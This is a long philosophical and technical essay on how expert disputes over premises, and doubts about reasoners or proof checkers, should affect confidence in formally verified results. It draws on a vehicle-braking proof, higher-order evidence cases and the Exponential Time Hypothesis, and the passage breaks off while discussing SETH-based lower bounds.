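# Whether confidence in a formal verification result should fall when credible experts dispute its premises

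## What a proof about a system establishes and what an objection can attack

Formal verification means proving that a mathematical model of a system satisfies a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must never do. A computer usually checks the proof step by step. Engineers apply the method to processors, operating-system kernels, aircraft software and parts of driverless cars, mostly where a fault could kill someone and testing cannot cover every situation.

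A proof about a system rests on premises about the hardware, the surroundings, and whether the specification captures what people want. Competent specialists sometimes dispute these premises, which raises the question of whether confidence in the system should then fall, and by how much. Two easy but opposite answers are that no expert's opinion can affect a theorem and that a proof experts argue about can't be worth much.

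Both answers conflate two claims. The proof establishes a conditional claim, that the system has the property if the premises hold. Passengers, buyers and regulators rely on a detached claim, that the system has the property, with the premises no longer mentioned. Disputing a premise can undermine the detached claim but not the conditional one.

### A vehicle and an obstacle

Suppose a controller must always stop a vehicle before an obstacle. The specification is that the vehicle's position x never passes the obstacle's position m. In the model, position changes at the rate v, the speed. Under braking, speed falls at a constant rate b until the vehicle stops, and the controller decides again at least every T seconds. In *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic*, Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2022) verified several controllers on a model much like this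 one.

A vehicle moving at speed v and braking at rate b needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. It can therefore stop in time exactly when v² ≤ 2b(m − x), where m − x is the distance it has left. This condition appears in Platzer's *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012). At 20 metres per second, with braking of 8 metres per second squared, the vehicle needs 25 metres. The controller may accelerate only if the vehicle could still brake in time at the next decision. *Relational Analysis of Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) uses the same rule in its one-dimensional example. With a decision every tenth of a second and an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the rule requires about 27.5 metres of clear road.

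In the proof, the stopping condition holds at the start because a premise requires it. Each cycle of the control loop preserves the condition. Under braking, v² and 2b(m − x) both shrink at the rate 2bv, so the difference between them stays the same, and the controller accelerates only when the condition will still hold afterwards. Whenever the condition holds, m − x cannot be negative because v² cannot be negative, so the vehicle has not passed the obstacle.

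Selvaraj and colleagues write results of this kind as (init) → [M](guarantee), which means that if the starting state satisfies *init*, every run of the model M leads only to states that satisfy *guarantee*. M can also contain conditions that do not appear in *init*. A modeller can write a test into the model, for instance that a requested acceleration lies between two limits, and the theorem then does not cover runs that fail the test. If the model includes the test "the brakes deliver at least b", a vehicle whose worn brake pads deliver less than b is not a counterexample, because the theorem does not cover it.

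A proof about a vehicle depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for the proof to apply to the real vehicle but that nobody has proved. It includes the compiler, the processor, the speed sensor and the proof checker. The checker here is typically KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete decisions. Its proofs can be too long for anyone to check by hand. One theorem in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) took 25,689 elementary steps and about 16 seconds, including 7 seconds of real-number arithmetic. Proof scripts can also stop working when the tool is updated. According to *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026), the original proofs for one vehicle controller relied on commands that recent releases of KeYmaera X no longer have.

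The conditional claim still covers every speed and every distance, which, as Platzer points out, no finite set of tests could do, because such a system has infinitely many states. In the design that Selvaraj and colleagues verified, any software may do the ordinary driving, because a small safety controller evaluates each request and passes on only a safe acceleration. But the theorem doesn't establish how well the brakes grip on a given road on a given day.

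### Three ways to object

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) defines an argument as valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. A valid argument is sound if its premises are also true. *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation* (Rushby, 2013) makes a matching distinction between logic doubt, which is doubt about the reasoning, and epistemic doubt, which is doubt about the knowledge that went into the premises. Machine checking largely removes logic doubt, but only human review can deal with epistemic doubt.

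A defeater is any reason that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. In *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012) distinguish three kinds, drawing on the philosopher John Pollock and the argumentation theorist Henry Prakken. All three can apply to the braking proof.

An undermining defeater attacks a premise. For example, a tyre engineer might object that the assumed deceleration of 8 metres per second squared applies to dry roads, and that this vehicle manages only 5 on wet asphalt. At that rate, the vehicle needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If it starts braking 25 metres from the obstacle, it hits the obstacle at about 12 metres per second.

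An undercutting defeater attacks the link from premises to conclusion. Suppose a theorem proves that a vehicle's position, x, stays short of an obstacle, but x marks the rear axle. Every premise can be true and the theorem correct, yet the front bumper, three and a half metres ahead of the axle, may not stop in time. Goodenough and Weinstock (2015), in *Using a Perfect Argument in an Imperfect World*, list this fault, a theorem that does not express the intended property, among the undercutting defeaters for any use of proof in a safety argument.

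A rebutting defeater is evidence against the conclusion itself. An example is a test driver's report that the prototype hit the barrier twice on Tuesday, even if the driver has no idea why.

How an objection is classified depends on how one lays out the argument. Goodenough and Weinstock treat the finished proof as a piece of evidence, so for them a bug in the proof is undermining and an unrealistic model is undercutting. In the braking example, the brake rate is an explicit premise, so the same complaint about realism is undermining. Rushby finds the distinctions too blurred to use, but they still help identify what a reply has to address. More friction data may answer the tyre engineer, but it will not address the bumper.

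Researchers in artificial intelligence have built formal systems, such as the prominent ASPIC+ framework, that work out which arguments survive when arguments conflict. Modgil and Prakken's *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* describes arguments as chains of two kinds of rule. A strict rule guarantees a true conclusion from true premises, while a defeasible rule makes the conclusion reasonable to believe until there is a reason against it. An objection can target an uncertain premise, a defeasible step or the conclusion of a defeasible step, but not a strict step or its conclusion. This is partly because anyone who accepts the premises of a deduction must accept its conclusion, so a reason to doubt the conclusion is a reason to doubt something it came from. Also, if direct attacks on strict conclusions could succeed, the accepted claims might contradict one another, or might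 include all the premises of a deduction without its conclusion.

So the driver's report has to travel backwards. If the vehicle hit the barrier and the deduction is valid, then a premise is false, or the theorem is about something other than the front of the vehicle. Not every formal system forces the objector to find the culprit. Cramer and Friese (2026), in *Satisfying Rationality Postulates of Structured Argumentation Through Deductive Support*, describe variants in which a rebuttal may target the conclusion of a strict rule, provided that the attacked argument is defeasible somewhere. They count it in favour of such variants that the ban can give odd results in a dialogue between two parties. That seems right for safety disputes, where people often see a failure long before they can explain it. A derivation with no defeasible step is still immune in those variants. (Whether signs that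 the reasoner is unreliable, which philosophers class as higher-order evidence, can lower confidence even in a valid deduction is a separate controversy.)

In ASPIC+, an undermining or rebutting attack fails if its target is strictly stronger than the attacker, while an undercutting attack succeeds regardless of relative strength. The tyre engineer's figure therefore has to be weighed against any friction tests that support the 8, but the bumper objection needs no such comparison once someone has confirmed where x lies.

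### How much doubt reaches the conclusion

A valid argument passes doubt on from its premises, and there is an exact limit to how much. Define the uncertainty of a statement as the probability that it is false. Then the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its premises:

1 − P(conclusion) ≤ the sum of (1 − P(premise)) over all premises.

This is Adams's bound, after the philosopher Ernest Adams, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Patrick Suppes with the first proof, in 1966. It holds because the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the chance of that is never more than the sum of the premises' separate chances of being false.

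Suppose the detached claim about the vehicle rests on four premises: the brakes deliver b, the sensors report speed and distance correctly, the controller runs every T seconds, and the code on board behaves like the controller in the model. If each premise has a credence (a degree of belief expressed as a probability) of 0.99, the uncertainties add up to 0.04, so credence in the conclusion should be at least 0.96. If the tyre engineer's objection then lowers credence in the brake premise to 0.70, the uncertainties add up to 0.30 + 0.03 = 0.33, and the lower bound falls to 0.67.

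The bound does not assume that the premises fail independently. If they did, all four would hold with probability 0.68, which is only slightly above the bound. The difference can be much larger in systems with many premises. Adams and Levine show in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* that when the conclusion needs every premise, its probability can be as low as the bound. A hundred such premises at 0.99 each therefore do not guarantee the conclusion any probability above zero, even if no expert disputes them.

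Redundancy can keep a disputed premise from lowering confidence in the conclusion. If the vehicle has a second braking system that would suffice alone, and credence in that system is 0.99, the brakes undermine the argument only if both systems fall short. That can't be more likely than the second system falling short, so the lower bound on confidence returns to 0.96 even though the dispute about the first system continues undiminished. It therefore helps to check whether the conclusion needs the disputed premise before asking how serious the dispute is.

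The 0.67 is a lower bound on the probability that the conclusion is true, because the conclusion can hold even when a premise is false. For example, if the brakes deliver 5 instead of 8, the vehicle may still stop in time because the obstacle is 80 metres away or the speed is low. Estimating the probability also requires knowing how often the conclusion is false when the premises fail.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put that quantity at the centre of their work on calculations of catastrophic risk, with the safety of the Large Hadron Collider as their test case. A report that puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, they argue, really gives the risk on the supposition that its own argument is sound. Write X for the failure and A for the soundness of the argument. The formula of total probability then gives

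P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

For the vehicle, let X be a collision with the obstacle. If the premises hold, the proof makes the first term zero. After the tyre engineer's objection, the probability that all the premises hold is between 67% and 70%; this calculation uses 70%. Suppose the chance of a collision when they fail is 10%. The risk is then 0 × 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.30, or 3%. Before the objection, when that probability was 96%, the risk was 0.4%. The detached claim is still very probably true, but for a braking system the more than sevenfold increase in risk is what matters.

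The 10% has to come from track tests, experience with similar vehicles, or the margin an engineer built in. It could not have come from the proof, which covers only the case where the premises hold. For the same reason, people who rely on a theorem tend to have thought least about this number.

Ord and colleagues give an example in which a report's risk estimate is one in a billion, its argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument leaves a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. A small doubt about the argument matters more when the claimed risk is lower, and "never hits the obstacle" claims no risk at all. They also divide soundness into the adequacy of the background theory, the adequacy of the model and the correctness of the calculations. Machine checking makes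 the calculations close to certain, and nobody seriously doubts Newtonian mechanics at 72 kilometres an hour. Nearly all the doubt about the braking proof is therefore about the adequacy of the model, which the checker cannot test.

### Which objections deserve weight

Jarzębowicz and Wardziński (2015), in *Integrating Confidence and Assurance Arguments*, reviewed the safety argument for an infusion pump, which had more than 600 elements. They recorded a doubt as a defeater only if the reviewer found it credible, because a reviewer can otherwise keep producing less and less believable ones. They still recorded 127 defeaters under this rule.

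An objection's weight depends on how much more likely it would be to arise if the premise were false than if it were true. By Bayes' rule, lowering confidence in a premise from 0.99 to 0.70 requires a likelihood ratio of about 42 to 1, which is high for an opinion. If a critic objects to every new driver-assistance system, the ratio is near one, because the critic would have objected whether or not the premise was true.

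An expert's competence raises the ratio only if it covers the point in dispute. The tyre engineer is an authority on wet asphalt but may not be one on the arithmetic inside KeYmaera X, and a logician's confidence in the proof is not evidence about tyres.

A specific reason raises it further, because others can check that reason. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes a method that records defeaters inside the safety argument itself. A reviewer can begin with no more than "I think there is something wrong here", but someone must then investigate and either dismiss the doubt or sharpen it into a definite counter-claim. An afternoon on a test track can confirm or refute "On wet asphalt it manages 5", whereas "The model is unrealistic" could be said of any model. The phrasing of a premise also matters. Rushby notes that doubts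 about a simple constraint, such as a maximum stopping distance, should be easier to resolve than doubts about the detailed equations behind it.

The fact that only one expert raises an objection is weak evidence against it. Rushby cites a study of three industrial safety cases in which two reviewers examined each case and found considerably different flaws.

Agreement between objectors counts only to the extent that they reached it independently. Similarly, Goodenough and colleagues report that two lines of argument for a claim need not give more confidence than one, because they may depend on each other. If a second tyre engineer has measured the braking on another track and raises the same objection with the same 42-to-1 force, credence in the brake premise falls from 70% to about 5%. It stays at 70% if the second engineer has only read the first one's report.

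## The pilot short of oxygen: whether signs of error weaken a valid deduction

A pilot flying to Hawaii wants to know whether she has enough fuel. A full tank would take her 20,000 miles, and hers is three-quarters full, so she can fly another 15,000. Hawaii was 16,000 miles away when she took off, and she has flown 5,000 miles towards it, so she has 11,000 left. Her sums are correct, and she concludes that she will make it. Air traffic control then warns her that her oxygen supply has dropped, and that this has probably distorted, without her noticing, any reasoning she did in the last five minutes. *Higher-Order Defeat Is Object-Independent* (DiPaolo 2016) gives these figures for a case devised by the philosopher Adam Elga.

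The warning could undermine the pilot's confidence in her deduction, which is the conditional claim that disputes about premises don't affect. It gives no reason to doubt the gauge or the map, so no premise is in dispute. Nor is it evidence that the fuel is short, and 15,000 is more than 11,000 whether or not she lacks oxygen. Philosophers call this kind of warning higher-order evidence, and when such evidence defeats a belief, they call it higher-order defeat. If such defeat is real, doubts about the person or program that checked a proof can lower confidence in the theorem itself.

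Higher-order evidence, unlike an ordinary objection, does not favour one conclusion over another. DiPaolo observes that if the pilot had concluded that her fuel would run out, the warning would have given her just as much reason to reconsider. A tyre engineer's measurement, by contrast, counts only against the claim that the vehicle stops in time. Christensen (2010) points out in *Higher-Order Evidence* that such evidence also bears on some people and not others. A controller on the ground who has the same figures and knows about the oxygen can do the subtraction and be sure of the answer. So the pilot should get someone else to repeat the calculation, since reading the gauge again would not help.

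### Hume's algebraist

David Hume raised this problem in "Of scepticism with regard to reason", a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He observes that the rules of mathematics are certain, but people make mistakes when applying them. For every demonstration, we must therefore also judge how often our understanding has gone wrong before, and in this way "all knowledge degenerates into probability". No algebraist, Hume writes, fully trusts a result on first finding it. Confidence grows with each rereading of the proof, grows more when friends approve, and is greatest when the learned world agrees. Merchants similarly lay out their accounts in a way that gives more security than their accountant's skill could give alone.

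Hume argues that even the simplest sums fall short of certainty. Adding up a long column of figures is just a series of additions of two numbers. If each addition were perfectly certain, the total would be too, but nobody thinks it is.

So far this is hard to deny. But Hume adds that the judgement about one's own reliability may also be mistaken, so one must discount it too, and that this discount is itself uncertain. He concludes that each new doubt weakens the original belief until, after endlessly many, nothing remains of it. *Probability and Skepticism About Reason in Hume's Treatise* defends this argument but reports that most commentators have considered it flawed. *Scepticism with regard to Reason* quotes the philosopher David Stove calling it "one of the worst arguments ever to impose itself on a man of genius".

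One can see what goes wrong from the arithmetic. If every new doubt simply multiplied confidence by 0.99, a hundred doubts would leave about 37% and a thousand would leave almost nothing. But that multiplication omits the chance that a judgement is right even though the assessment of it was wrong. (Ord and colleagues add the corresponding term to calculations of catastrophic risk.) Suppose a judgement is right 99% of the time when the assessment of it is right, and 50% of the time when the assessment is wrong. If r is the probability that each judgement in the endless series is right, then

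r = 0.99r + 0.5(1 − r), which gives r = 0.5/0.51, or about 98%.

Confidence levels off there. On these figures, each level has 0.49 times the influence of the one below, so a change of mind ten levels up moves the result by less than a thousandth. Peijnenburg and Atkinson argue more generally that an endless hierarchy of probability statements can still leave the original proposition with a definite probability. Schechter, in *Rational Self-Doubt and the Failure of Closure*, adds that a person who reviews their own confidence need not expect to find it too high, since it could as easily be too low.

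*Hume's pivotal argument, and his supposed obligation of reason* raises a more basic objection, that reason doesn't oblige anyone to keep iterating in the first place. Hume himself thought that nature prevents it, because the mind can't sustain such strained reflections and people go on believing as before. Either way, the argument's modest opening claim still stands, and a reasoner's track record is relevant to how far anyone should trust a demonstration. An auditor can fairly ask who checked the proof checker, and who checked the people who checked it, but the series of questions doesn't by itself reduce confidence to nothing.

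### Whether the pilot should lose confidence

Christensen's main example is a volunteer who solves a trivial logic puzzle. All bulls are fierce and Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, so Ferdinand is not a bull. The volunteer then learns that the coffee contained a drug that makes 80% of people get nearly all such puzzles wrong while they feel perfectly normal. The other 20% are immune. Christensen holds that the volunteer should become much less confident, even if the volunteer happens to be immune and reasoned flawlessly. He answers those who disagree with a variant in which the reasoner is a doctor working out a medication dose for a critically ill patient. Writing that prescription without asking someone else to confirm the dose would be wrong, and he thinks this is because the doctor should no longer be confident of the answer.

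The volunteer might reply, "My answer is correct, and the drug makes people answer incorrectly, so I must be immune." This reply is absurd, because the volunteer has watched videos of drugged people insisting on wrong answers in just this way. Yet it isn't circular in any textbook sense, since it relies only on the puzzle, the answer given and the drug's known effects. Christensen concludes that one must "bracket" one's original reasons, setting them aside at least in part, even when they are conclusive. The pilot likewise has to set aside her subtraction, even though she can still see that it is right.

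This raises a problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* sets out. The pilot's evidence entails that she has enough fuel, and it still does after she is warned about her oxygen, because the warning adds to her evidence without removing any. If rationality requires people to believe what their evidence entails, she must believe that she has enough fuel. But if the warning defeats her belief, rationality also requires her to suspend judgement.

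Maria Lasonen-Aarnio argues in *Higher‐Order Evidence and the Limits of Defeat* (2014) that evidence of a flaw in one's reasoning can't always defeat the resulting belief. Suppose it could, and that justified beliefs come from following good rules. Writing exceptions into the rules wouldn't help, because evidence could then cast doubt on whether one had applied a rule and its exceptions correctly. Ranking the rules wouldn't help either, because one could doubt the ranking. Rules that allowed for doubts at every level would be too complicated for anyone to follow, so they couldn't guide belief.

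She also considers a master rule that gives the right response to every possible situation. Suppose that, according to a chart of this rule, you should believe a certain claim, but a trustworthy oracle says the chart's advice for your present situation is wrong. If the oracle's testimony defeats that advice, the supposedly correct rule was incorrect.

Conee (2021), in *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment*, accepts that the complexity argument is powerful against theories on which justification consists in following rules. But a theory can explain what makes a belief justified without giving instructions, much as an account of what knowledge is need not tell anyone how to get it. Conee also argues that the oracle story assumes a combination nobody has shown to be possible. Once a trustworthy oracle denies that you are justified in believing the claim, you are no longer justified,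 so a correct master rule would imply withholding judgement rather than believing. The advice that the oracle refutes is therefore never what the rule actually implies. This reply seems right as far as it goes, though it works by making the theory less useful to a pilot who wants to know what to do.

Lasonen-Aarnio and several others conclude that the pilot may rationally believe both that she has enough fuel and that her reasoning was probably unsound. Philosophers call this level-splitting. It is attractive because it uses all her evidence, since she bases her belief about the fuel on the gauges and her belief about her reasoning on the warning. But it has strange consequences. The philosopher Sophie Horowitz, whose objection the Stanford Encyclopedia reports, notes that a pilot who met this situation repeatedly could compare her answers with what she believes about the fuel, find that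 they matched every time, and conclude that the lack of oxygen never affected her reasoning. Whiting, in *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence*, describes a detective who has good evidence that the butler is innocent but whose assistant says that this belief is irrational. A level-splitting detective would decide to release the butler and advise colleagues to stop the release.

Other philosophers think the pilot should ignore the warning. Some hold that people always have sufficient grounds, independent of experience, for true beliefs about what rationality requires, and that these grounds defeat misleading testimony. Whiting doubts that such grounds are always available to fallible people, and that they always outweigh the testimony when they are available.

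Christensen holds that respecting logic and taking account of one's own fallibility are both genuine ideals, and that the pilot can't satisfy both. Even her best available belief falls short of one of them, just as someone who breaks a promise to relieve suffering does the right thing but still breaks a promise. Whiting raises the objection that people can't be obliged to do the impossible, and that it is odd to call someone irrational when they had no better option. Knoks (2020), in *Defeasibility in Epistemology*, avoids this objection by treating the ideals as requirements that allow exceptions, so that they can conflict without leaving the pilot in a dilemma.

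None of this settles how far the pilot's confidence should fall. Christensen reports that people he asked about the drugged volunteer gave answers ranging from no more than 20% confidence to no loss of confidence. *Higher-order evidence and legal cross-examination* (De Benedetto and Peruzzi, 2026) surveys four proposed mechanisms of higher-order defeat and finds that none comes with necessary or sufficient conditions, or with details of how beliefs should change. The size of the drop has to be based on something else, such as the error rate of people in the pilot's condition. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version of the case, pilots at her altitude get such calculations right only half the time. With an error rate that high, the case for rechecking hardly depends on which philosopher is right.

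### Long chains of small steps

The pilot had a specific warning, but Schechter argues that ordinary fallibility is enough to undermine the justification for a conclusion if the deduction is long. He is arguing against closure, the principle that a belief is justified if someone competently deduces it from justified beliefs. Closure already faces a problem when there are many premises, because their small uncertainties add up, as in Adams's bound. Many philosophers thought the principle was safe when there is only one premise, because there is nothing to add up, and in probability theory the conclusion of a valid argument from one premise is at least as probable as the premise.

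Suppose someone makes a very long series of simple deductions, each starting from the conclusion of the one before. The starting premise is justified and every step is correct. The person has no reason to suspect any particular step, but ought to suspect a mistake somewhere, so it would be irresponsible to be very confident of the last line. If each step preserved justification completely, the last line would be as well justified as the first. So closure fails at some step. Schechter attributes this to a very slight drop in rational confidence at every step.

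Suppose someone carries out 1,000 steps, with an independent 99.99% chance of getting each one right. The chance of making no slips is 0.9999^1000, or about 90%. For 10,000 steps it is 37%. If a second reading catches nine in ten slips, the figure for 1,000 steps rises to 99%, which is Hume's point about the algebraist who runs over the proof again. These are the chances that the derivation has no errors, and the conclusion may be true even if it has some. They also assume that slips are independent. A tired person's slips tend to come in bunches, which leaves more derivations with no slips for the same average error rate.

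A level-splitter would say that the person is justified in believing the conclusion but not in believing that their belief is justified. Schechter replies with Elga's example of the pilot. If the pilot's belief were justified and she only had an excuse for checking it, she would be free not to check, but not checking would be irresponsible.

Another objection draws on the philosopher David Lewis, who compared a method of reasoning to a magazine that rates consumer products. Such a magazine can't coherently recommend a rival's ratings over its own, and perhaps people can't coherently distrust their own basic rules of inference. Schechter isn't sure what to make of this, but he notes that his argument would hold even if it were true, because the main worry about a long deduction is that someone has misapplied a good rule, not that the rule is bad.

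He gives more attention to the worry that if every rule needs supervision, the rules for supervising need it too, and nobody could ever start reasoning. He answers that people should check as much as is reasonable given their resources, and that those with greater resources have a greater duty to check. Justification then depends partly on the resources checking would take, which matters a good deal once machines can do the checking.

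### When experts reject a proof

Evidence of error may also come from other people. In the 1980s, the philosopher Philip Kitcher used this possibility in *The Nature of Mathematical Knowledge* to argue against the traditional view that proofs give a priori warrant, an entitlement to believe that doesn't rest on experience. Kitcher requires such a warrant to survive whatever experiences the person might have had. But if a mathematician followed a correct proof in a world where the leading experts rejected it and offered plausible objections, she would no longer be entitled to believe the theorem because she had followed the proof, even if the experts were wrong. Her entitlement in the actual world therefore depends partly on the absence of such a challenge, so it isn't a priori in Kitcher's sense.

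The philosopher Hartry Field has resisted this kind of conclusion. According to Christensen's account, Field at first argued that the disbelief of famous logicians isn't strictly evidence against a logical truth, because it would make no difference to an ideal thinker without computational limits. Christensen objects that it would, because even a perfect reasoner could receive strong, misleading evidence of having taken a reason-distorting drug, and being perfect wouldn't make it rational to ignore that evidence. Field later excluded evidence that depends on the reliability of the people who believe or disbelieve the claim. Albert Casullo has developed another reply, that Kitcher's condition is too strong. A warrant is a priori because of where its support comes from, and experience may be able to take away support that it didn't provide.

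This dispute is less relevant to users of proofs than it looks. Field doesn't deny that ordinary people should lose confidence in a complicated logical truth when experts disagree with them, and Casullo's position also allows this. They differ from Kitcher over whether the term "a priori" still applies. Someone deciding whether to rely on a theorem can leave that question open and ask how likely the experts would be to object if the proof were sound.

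In *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics* (2021), Silvia De Toffoli holds that an argument can justify belief in a theorem even if it contains an undetected error. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 argument for the four-colour theorem until Percy Heawood found the flaw in 1890. If only a genuine proof can justify belief, careful mathematicians had no justification for believing the theorem during those eleven years. De Toffoli argues that this standard is too strict. On her account, an argument can justify belief if it is shareable, if people who have checked all its parts accept it as a proof, and if it broadly meets the standards of the mathematicians it addresses. She calls such an argument a "simil-proof". In her view, the main purpose of justification is to ensure that the community can find and correct its members' inevitable mistakes.

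On her account, an expert's objection to a particular step is part of the process that justifies belief in the theorem, so ignoring it would weaken the justification even if the step later proved sound. A bare report that some expert doesn't believe the result matters much less, because it gives nobody anything to correct.

### When a machine does the checking

An engineer who relies on a machine-checked proof has usually not followed it. The KeYmaera X proof, for example, has 25,689 elementary steps, and a person with a 99.99% chance of getting each step right would have less than an 8% chance of getting them all right. A machine's errors don't build up this way. Unless the hardware fails, a program that applies a rule correctly once will do so the ten-thousandth time, and a faulty program will go wrong whenever the fault comes into play. Most of the doubt is therefore about the program,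 and it grows with the length of the proof only to the extent that a longer proof uses more of the code.

This changes the problem, because the engineer can treat the checker like a thermometer. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* shows that ordinary probability theory copes well with doubts about instruments. Let p be one's credence in a claim before the reading, and r the chance that the instrument reads correctly, whether or not the claim is true. After a favourable reading, credence should be

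p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − r)).

Suppose an engineer is 80% confident that a theorem holds, and the checker, which is right 99.9% of the time, accepts the proof. Her confidence rises to about 99.98%. If she then learns that a fault makes this release of the checker no better than a coin toss, r falls to 0.5 and the formula puts her confidence back at 80%. She loses only the support that came from the checker.

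The fit isn't perfect, because the theorem, if true, is a logical truth, and standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1 even before anyone runs a checker. The engineer's 80% measures her uncertainty about what follows from what. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* argues that treating one's reasoning as an instrument fails for a related kind of uncertainty, about what one's evidence makes it rational to believe. Still, people routinely assign such credences, and the arithmetic is a reasonable guide.

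Christensen's bracketing hardly applies here, because the engineer has no insight into the proof to set aside. She has only a report that a program accepted it, and a fault in the program undercuts that report in the ordinary way. News of the fault also affects everyone who relies on the same checker, whereas the pilot's lack of oxygen did not affect the controller on the ground. Someone who has worked through a short proof by hand is in a better position, because their own reasoning does not depend on the checker.

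Level-splitting seems less defensible here than in the pilot's case. The pilot had at least seen for herself that 15,000 is more than 11,000. An engineer who believed a theorem only because of the checker, and also believed that the checker was broken, would be approving the braking controller while asking her colleagues to block its release. She probably has no grounds independent of experience for trusting 25,689 steps that she has never read. Lasonen-Aarnio's endless levels have a counterpart here, since whatever checks the checker can itself be doubted. Designers usually keep the part of the checker that has to be correct short enough for people to read, which doesn't end the series but leaves much less to doubt.

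Even if Christensen is right that ideals conflict, the conflict need not last, because the engineer can run the proof through a repaired version of the checker or translate it for a checker that other people wrote. Schechter's standard is demanding here. The long proof took only about 16 seconds to check, so someone who hears of a relevant fault has no good excuse for not checking the proof again.

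Disbelief alone from Kitcher's experts loses some of its force against such a proof, since a working checker has already ruled out most of the slips they might suspect. Their objection keeps its full force if they can point to a fault, for instance by getting the same checker to accept a contradiction, which anyone can then reproduce. Such a proof only partly meets De Toffoli's requirement that an argument be shareable. The proof file is easy to pass on and run again, but hardly anyone can read it, and a checker won't detect that x marks the rear axle when it should mark the bumper. People have to catch that kind of mistake, so the definitions and the theorem statement need to be readable even if the proof is not.

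The conclusion of the braking argument can be false only if a premise is false or the deduction is faulty, so the chance of a faulty deduction can be added to the uncertainties of the premises in Adams's bound. After the tyre engineer's objection, those uncertainties came to 0.33. A one-in-a-thousand chance that the checker wrongly accepted the proof raises the total to 0.331. A critic of the checker would have to show a 0.29 chance that the accepted proof was faulty to raise the bound as much as the tyre engineer did.

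## The Exponential Time Hypothesis: theorems that rested on a disputed premise

The pilot's warning cast doubt on a deduction whose premises nobody questioned. In theoretical computer science, specialists accept the proofs of many theorems but disagree about their premises. These theorems have the form "if this hypothesis is true, that problem has no fast algorithm". In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each proved that one of the most widely used hypotheses, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, is false. Few disputes about a premise end so clearly, so we can ask what such a theorem was worth while the experts disagreed and what is left of it now.

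### From formulas to strings

The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true-or-false values to variables makes every clause in a list true. Each clause, such as "x or y or not z", has at most three variables. k-SAT is the same problem with up to k variables per clause. Trying every assignment to n variables takes about 2^n steps, and in 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that any algorithm for 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case.

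Lance Fortnow defines the hypothesis and its strong form in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with Bill Gasarch. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps. The strong form (SETH) is that, for every ε > 0, there is a clause length k at which no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1 − ε)n) steps. If SETH were true, nobody could solve k-SAT in 2^(0.95n) steps for every k. SETH implies ETH, and ETH implies P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

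SETH extrapolated from a pattern in the known algorithms. In his lecture slides *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, the complexity theorist Ryan Williams gives the best known running time for k-SAT as about 2^(n − n/k). That is 2^(0.67n) for k = 3 and 2^(0.99n) for k = 100, so the saving shrinks as the clauses get longer.

One of the best-known results based on SETH is about edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. Turning "brake" into "break" takes two edits, inserting an e after the r and deleting the last e. Biologists use the measure to compare DNA sequences. The textbook method fills in a table with a cell for every pair of positions, so two strings of n characters take about n² steps. Backurs and Indyk (2014), in *Edit Distance Cannot Be Computed in Strongly Subquadratic Time*, proved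 that if SETH is true, no algorithm finds the exact distance in n^(2 − δ) steps for any fixed δ > 0. Computer scientists call an algorithm that fast "truly subquadratic".

The proof turns a formula into a pair of strings. Zhou (2026), in *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT*, spells out a standard first step. Split the N variables into two halves and list all 2^(N/2) assignments to each half. For every assignment, write a row with one digit per clause: 0 if the assignment already makes that clause true, and 1 if it doesn't. Zhou's example is the formula

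(x₁ or y₁) and (not x₁ or y₂) and (x₂ or not y₁).

Setting x₁ false and x₂ true satisfies the last two clauses, which gives the row 100. Setting y₁ true and y₂ false satisfies only the first, which gives 011. These rows have no 1 in the same position, so the two half-assignments together satisfy every clause. If y₁ and y₂ are both false, the second row becomes 110. Both rows then have a 1 in the first position, and the first clause fails.

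The formula therefore has a solution exactly when the two lists contain a pair of rows, one from each, with no 1 in common. Finding such a pair is the Orthogonal Vectors problem. Another construction encodes the lists as two strings whose edit distance reveals whether such a pair exists. The strings have length n of about 2^(N/2), up to a factor polynomial in N. An algorithm that found edit distances in n^1.9 steps would then solve the formula in about (2^(N/2))^1.9 = 2^(0.95N) steps, whatever the clause length, which would contradict SETH.

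### What the specialists believed

Fortnow explained in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that researchers relied on such hypotheses because they had no tools for proving strong lower bounds without them. He was replying to the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, who had complained that the press oversold theoretical results, including the supposed impossibility of improving on the known algorithm for edit distance. Backurs and Indyk had put the premise in their title, which ends "(unless SETH is false)", but other people left it out when they repeated the conclusion. Fortnow agreed that nobody could be completely confident in SETH, but he thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove it soon. Another reply to Vardi, *Waves, Hazards, and Guesses*, compared these hypotheses with the guesses that physicists use to organise theories and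 plan large experiments.

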